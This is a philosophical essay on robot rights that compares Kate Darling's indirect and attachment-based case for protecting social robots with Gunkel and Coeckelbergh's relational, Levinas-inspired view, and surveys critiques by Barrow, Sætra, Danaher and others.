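Flattery argues that if sentient-like robots endanger people by tempting them into cruelty, then giving the robots rights is a way of managing a risk that manufacturers created, and it would be simpler not to create it. He concludes that anyone who accepts this case for robot rights should also accept a principle he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which designers should make robots seem as little like feeling beings as possible, other things being equal. Having fewer sentient-like robots would reduce the risk to people and avoid a contentious change in the law.

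Kant had no such option with dogs, since nobody designed them or chose to bring the species into the world. People can decide whether and how to build robots before anyone has a chance to be cruel to them. Margaret Boden and colleagues had already proposed that designers should keep a robot's machine nature transparent, so that it does not exploit vulnerable users. Flattery notes that a transparent panel over the circuits could satisfy their rule but not his. If people react to a whimper whatever they believe about its source, showing them the circuits won't stop the reaction.

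The principle doesn't forbid Roombas, though some owners treat these robot vacuum cleaners as pets. Flattery is concerned with involuntary reactions to signs of feeling, and people can choose to make a pet of almost anything, as many did with rocks in the 1970s. Other moral reasons can also override the principle, so a robot that needs an expressive face to do valuable work in healthcare might be worth the risk.

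The result is awkward for Darling, whose argument starts from robots that people enjoy and grow fond of. Her argument ends up close to Bryson's advice to build robots to which nobody could owe anything, although Bryson argues for it differently. The result also gives Gunkel's complaint a practical meaning, because a law made purely for people's sake could serve them equally well by protecting the robots or by ensuring that there were none to protect. But a robot that is never built loses nothing, so this troubles only someone who already thinks that the robots matter.

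### Gunkel and Coeckelbergh on Kant's argument

Gunkel has not always resisted Kant's argument. Three years before *Robot Rights*, he apparently found it useful for getting people to think about machines that feel nothing. In *Why We Need an Ethical Enlightenment in AI Relations* (2015), an article drawn from an interview, Daniel Faggella describes him bringing up Kant's view that kicking a dog diminishes the moral sphere in which people live, and applying it to AI. The article records no objection from Gunkel, and quotes him as saying that "it's not about the machine" and that what will matter is how humans relate to AI. The passage on Kant is Faggella's paraphrase, though, and Gunkel may have meant only to start a discussion, so it would be unfair to call this an endorsement.

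Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, who have often written together, developed the relational view, on which moral standing arises in how beings meet and respond to one another. In *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010), Coeckelbergh contrasted this view with both direct arguments, which start from the robot's moral standing, and indirect ones, which start from the person's. He shared Gunkel's discomfort with indirect arguments and thought they clashed with the intuition that concern for a being should come at least partly from that being's own good.

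In 2021, however, Coeckelbergh offered four indirect arguments of his own. One adapts Kant, but the test is how a person's character looks to himself and to others. Coeckelbergh therefore does not have to show that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people, but the wrongness of abusing a robot then depends partly on what other people think of the abuse. Another argument rests on attachment: a visitor should not hit a care robot that comforts a patient, out of respect for the patient's feelings. A third concerns robots that people play or work with. Others should not damage these robots, for the same reason that they should not harm a blind person's guide dog, whether or not the dog has moral claims of its own.

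His remaining argument is that anyone who is seriously unsure whether a robot has moral standing should err on the side of caution. He counts this as indirect because it starts from a person's uncertainty. But the caution is meant to avoid wronging the robot, so the concern seems to be for the robot itself. Of the four arguments, this one is the least vulnerable to Gunkel's objection. It also gives Pleo little protection, because hardly anyone is seriously unsure whether Pleo has moral standing.

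Coeckelbergh says that he does not see how robots could have moral standing in their own right, but he presents his indirect arguments as additions to any direct ones that might succeed. He also applies them to humans. A soldier persuaded by propaganda that the enemy is less than human may still hold back from cruelty because of what it would do to his character, or because he feels sympathy when they meet. The prisoner he spares still has full moral standing, even though the soldier acted for a lesser reason. Gunkel's objection applies to an argument that gives only such reasons for protecting a being that deserves protection for its own sake, as Kant's did for dogs.

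## Whether Gunkel's own view differs from Darling's

Gunkel rejects all four positions in his scheme, including the one he assigns to Darling, and proposes a fifth that he calls "thinking otherwise". He takes it from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), who held that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what things are. Under most moral theories, people first determine what a being is and then decide how to treat it. Levinas thought that people are already responsible to others before they ask what those others are.

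### Levinas and the Other

Suppose a woman hears a cry outside her house at night. It might come from a child, a drunk or a fox. She has to respond before she can find out, and even staying in bed is a response. Levinas called whoever confronts us in this way the Other. He said that the Other has a "face", by which he meant the way another person addresses me and exceeds any idea I have of him, more than a set of features. The face makes a demand without words. A commentator whom Schröder quotes in *Robots and Rights* puts that demand as "do not kill me".

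Levinas had human beings in mind. In a 1986 interview he would not entirely deny that a dog has a face, but he said he didn't know whether a snake has one. The philosopher Matthew Calarco built on this uncertainty in *Zoographies* (2008), arguing that if nobody can say where the face begins and ends, people must allow that "anything might take on a face" and keep that possibility open. Gunkel applies this argument to robots. According to Barrow's *Thinking unwise*, Gunkel admits near the end of *Robot Rights* that Levinas's Other is "unapologetically human" and says that his own reading goes "in excess of Levinas".

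Calarco's argument gives people a reason not to exclude robots in advance. It doesn't show that any robot has a face, or what would count as evidence that one did.

Danaher finds an ambiguity in Gunkel's claim that people are "obligated to respond" to others before they know anything about them. It could mean that, in practice, people have to act before they have worked out what they are dealing with. That is true but has no moral content. Or it could mean that the Other has a moral claim on them from the start, which is more interesting but needs an argument.

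The ambiguity matters in Pleo's case because the owner, unlike the woman who hears the cry, already knows what he is dealing with. Gunkel says, in a passage that Schröder quotes, that the ethical question comes first "in terms of both temporal sequence and status". For Pleo's owner it doesn't come first in time, so Gunkel must show that it comes first in status, and that what the owner knows about the toy therefore cannot cancel what he owes it.

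### The relational view in its current form

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, base moral standing on how people relate and respond to a being. They argue that the properties view gets the order wrong, because people first treat something as mattering and later "find" in it the properties that seem to justify this. For example, a family that takes in a stray dog, names it and lets it sleep on the bed soon talks about what the dog thinks and feels. The properties view treats the dog's mind as the reason for taking it seriously, whereas Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think the family came to see that mind by living with the dog.

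This may well describe how people come to attribute minds, but the dog could feel pain before anyone gave it a name. The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a similar objection, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote. He thinks Gunkel is probably right that people don't list a being's properties and then work out how to treat it, but he still thinks mental properties help determine which treatment is appropriate.

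They reply that they never meant to do without properties, only to change what properties do. Borrowing from Kant, they say that people can know only how a thing appears to them, not what it is in itself, so properties count as they appear within a relationship. This reply brings them closer to Darling, whom Gunkel criticised for basing her case on how robots appear.

### The two differences Gunkel claims

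In *The Other Question*, Gunkel expects readers to find his view very similar to Darling's, since both set aside what the robot is and start from how people encounter it. But he claims two differences.

Gunkel says Darling would protect robots because people project human feelings onto them. A robot then matters to the extent that people see themselves in it, which is anthropocentric in the sense that humans are the measure of what matters. Levinas thought that treating the Other as a copy of oneself denies what makes the Other different. Gunkel also says Darling leaves humans in the privileged position of deciding what to protect. For Levinas, the Other interrupts the self and calls it to account, so the self is not in charge.

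The point about projection fits Darling's 2012 paper better than *The New Breed*, where she compares robots with animals instead of humans. But she still expects the law to favour cute robots, so which robots it protects would depend on projection.

Gunkel has to explain how a robot confronts someone as an Other, if not by resembling something alive. One of his examples is Jibo, a household robot that its makers advertised as something between a thing and a member of the family. Jibo attracted attention by talking and by moving expressively, and these are the cues that prompt anthropomorphism in Darling's account. If they are also what gives Jibo a face, Gunkel's view still depends on projection.

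### A toy dinosaur and a warehouse robot

A man kicks a Pleo across his living room. A warehouse worker kicks a flat, wheeled robot that carries shelves and that nobody has feelings for.

On Darling's view, the man owes Pleo nothing, but he may have a duty to other people not to kick it, either because abusing lifelike things makes him rougher with them or because enough people want the law to forbid it. It is undecided whether kicking robots has that effect and whether public distaste is reason enough for a law. The worker has a duty only to the warehouse's owner, for any damage. The box doesn't whimper, so he has no sympathy to override, and the public isn't asking for its protection. If the staff grew fond of the box, Darling's first argument would start to apply, though her definition of a social robot would still exclude it.

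On Gunkel's view, if Pleo confronts the man as an Other, the man owes a response to Pleo itself, and the kick may wrong it. This separates Gunkel from Darling more than either of the two differences he names, because she offers robots protection without moral standing and he allows that they might have it. But his view doesn't settle whether Pleo is an Other for a man who sees only a toy, or what response Pleo is owed. People can usually work out what would be good for a dog, but nothing seems to be good or bad for Pleo.

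The warehouse robot is a harder test. Darling's attachment argument covers only robots that people have feelings for, while Gunkel has to allow that the warehouse robot might take on a face. If a robot has moral standing only when people actually respond to it as an Other, this one has none, and Gunkel reaches the same verdict as Darling. If a robot can call for a response that nobody gives, the warehouse robot may have moral standing. But then the shelf on top of it may have standing too, and Gunkel provides no way to distinguish the two.

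When Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write about animals, they seem to need a call that people can fail to hear. They criticise industrial farming for treating animals as raw material, as a "what" instead of a "who". A slaughterhouse worker may feel nothing for the pigs and still wrong them, because he is missing the fact that they suffer. We can't point to a comparable fact about the box, and the relational view discourages people from looking for one.

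Gunkel can also appeal to a robot's role, since the 2025 chapter says a robot's moral and legal standing should depend on the part it plays in society. In his Sentience Institute interview, he mentioned twelve American states that had given delivery robots the rights of pedestrians, to settle who goes first at a crossing. A warehouse could likewise give its robots right of way. That rule would be clear, but its purpose would be to keep traffic moving, and it would have nothing to do with faces. Gunkel said in the same interview that today's robots have no interests but that "we have interests", and that people need to fit robots into morality and law in a way "that makes sense for us". This makes humans the reason for protecting robots, which is what he objected to in Darling's use of Kant.

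### Humans as the judge

Danaher doubts that anyone can give up the position of judge. He argues that people always meet others from their own point of view, and that rights need institutions with the power to enforce them. He is right about legal rights, but enforcing a right is different from creating it. A court that frees a wrongly convicted man has power over him, yet it recognises a right he already had. Gunkel could say that the Other's claim likewise binds people whether or not they honour it.

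Gunkel's own wording makes this defence difficult. Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes his earlier book *The Machine Question* (2012), which favoured "an uncontrolled and incomprehensible exposure to the face of the Other" over deliberate decisions about whom to include. But in the later *Robot Rights*, the question includes "how I decide" to respond, in a line that Kalpokas quotes in his LSE review. The 2025 chapter describes moral standing as "decided and conferred". Coeckelbergh himself noticed the problem in his review of *The Machine Question*, writing, as Barrow reports, that Gunkel wants to avoid "anthropocentric domination" and yet "thinks that it is up to us to decide".

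Barrow extends this to argue that the relational view is itself anthropocentric. Gunkel had complained that when humans define personhood they make themselves "both judge and jury". The relational view has no fixed criteria, but a human still assesses each relationship. Humans also control which relationships arise, since they choose whether to bring a robot home.

Every moral theory has human judges, but in theories that protect animals, the judges can be wrong about the animals. A scientist who concludes that lobsters feel no pain may be mistaken, because their pain doesn't depend on her conclusion. If a robot's moral standing comes from its relationship with humans, there is nothing about the robot for them to be mistaken about. Barrow's objection therefore works against the version of Gunkel's view on which standing depends on how people actually respond. It has less force if the Other's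 call can go unheard, though the shelf is a problem for that version.

Gunkel objected that for Darling "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things". Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, replies that this is equally true of Gunkel's relational view, which derives moral standing from how humans perceive and treat other things. The 2025 chapter supports Sætra's point in almost the same words: "What ultimately matters is how we interact with these technologies and perceive them."

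Sætra grants that relational thinkers have moved past human chauvinism, since they are willing to give other things moral standing, but he objects that humans still assign all the value. He also finds the relationships oddly one-sided. Relational theories in animal ethics usually require some mutuality, but in robot ethics it seems not to matter what, if anything, happens in the robot.

He uses Paro, the robotic seal, to illustrate a further difficulty. If someone's rapport with one Paro creates obligations, they extend only to that Paro and not to the identical one beside it. If the potential for such a bond is enough, every Paro qualifies, but only because they all have the features that make bonding possible, which would be a properties view again. If the feeling of a relationship is enough, a child's security blanket also qualifies, as does the volleyball that the castaway befriends in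 the film *Cast Away*.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to Sætra that the properties he takes for the cause of a relationship may be its effect, so the properties view is really a relational view. This is hard to believe of Paro, whose designers gave it fur and large eyes before anyone had a relationship with it. In the chapter, they don't answer his charge that humans assign all the value. They list the avoidance of "anthropocentric bias" among the strengths of the relational view because it can include animals, ecosystems and machines, but Sætra had already granted that it can include them.

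### When people respond differently

Gunkel asked Darling whose feelings count, and Barrow asks Gunkel a similar question about relationships. One of Barrow's examples is Boomer, a military robot whose unit held a funeral for it and gave it two medals. Other soldiers might see just another machine of a standard model. Barrow also asks on what grounds a family could condemn a stranger who mistreated their Jibo, if the stranger has no relationship with the robot or with them. He thinks that an account of moral standing should give everyone a reason to protect a being that has it, and that the relational view gives reasons only to those already involved. Where two people's relationships with the same robot conflict, the view provides no way to decide whose response is right.

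According to Barrow, Gunkel in *Robot Rights* answers the charge of relativism by adopting ethical pluralism, a middle position between "anything goes" and a single absolute standard. Barrow objects that pluralists normally accept several basic values, while Gunkel rejects any basic values fixed in advance.

The 2025 chapter quotes the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, for whom relativism means that people have to establish standards "cooperatively" and keep renewing them. It also draws on Coeckelbergh's argument that moral standing becomes a social fact once a community has established it, so individuals can't make it up. This would help the family with the Jibo, because if their community recognised the moral standing of household robots, its norms would bind the stranger however he felt.

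But communities can be wrong. Slave-owning societies made it a social fact that some people counted for less, and critics needed a reason to reject that fact. Levinas supplies one, since the enslaved person's face makes an ethical demand whatever the community says. For robots, the two parts of the answer diverge. In Darling's workshop, most of the people who had just refused to hit a Pleo called legal protection for robots ridiculous, so if social facts decide the matter, Pleo is a toy. If the face decides it instead, Gunkel still has to say whether the woman who held Pleo in her arms or someone who feels nothing for it is right.

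Darling's view gives more guidance here because she leaves the decision to lawmakers, who can count votes, look at evidence and draw a line, even an arbitrary one. People then know what they may do, although her procedure doesn't show that the line is morally correct.

### Putting human welfare first

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) see no need to escape anthropocentrism. They answer the charge with "this is exactly the point", because their concern is human welfare. They deny that robots are the kind of thing anyone could grant or refuse rights to. In their view the debate distracts from biased software, lost privacy and the exploitation of workers, so in the warehouse example they would presumably ask about the people working next to the box.

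They also object to Gunkel's comparison of robots with groups whom the powerful once excluded, such as women and enslaved people. They argue that dehumanising people means using them as instruments, and that a robot is a prime example of an instrument, so the comparison demeans the people in those groups.

Birhane and van Dijk still think people should look after artefacts, because doing so respects the people who made them or gave them as gifts. Barrow answers on Gunkel's behalf that Boomer's unit held a funeral because of what the soldiers had been through with that robot, not to honour its manufacturer, and that others of the same model got no medals. This explains the soldiers' motives well, but it doesn't show that Boomer could be wronged.

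On cruelty, Birhane and van Dijk come surprisingly close to Darling. They compare the robot to the actor in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who only pretended to receive electric shocks. Some participants were still badly shaken, and one checked the death notices in a local newspaper. Similarly, they say, abusing a robot does it no injustice, and the only possible victims are the abuser and perhaps society, which may have reason to reject such practices. The comparison is imperfect because Milgram's participants believed they were hurting a man, while people who kick a Pleo know it is a toy.

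### How surveys of the field place them

In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a review of 294 works, Harris and Anthis (2021) distinguish Darling's view from Gunkel's. They cite Darling among writers who favour moral consideration for artificial entities because it indirectly benefits human society, especially people's character. They credit Gunkel and Coeckelbergh with a separate "social-relational" framework, the main approach in 23 of the works.

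This supports Gunkel's claim to be doing something different, but it classifies Darling only by her Kantian argument, and her attachment argument is much closer to Gunkel's. Harris brings the two strands closer in his later history of the field. His discussion of social-relational ethics includes writers who worried that mistreating robots could affect how people treat one another, and he describes their concerns as related.

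Darling does not appear to have published a reply to Gunkel. Her later demand for evidence is relevant to his criticisms, but she doesn't present it as an answer to him. She has never claimed to remove humans from the position of judge, and her proposals are about legislation, which people would have to pass.
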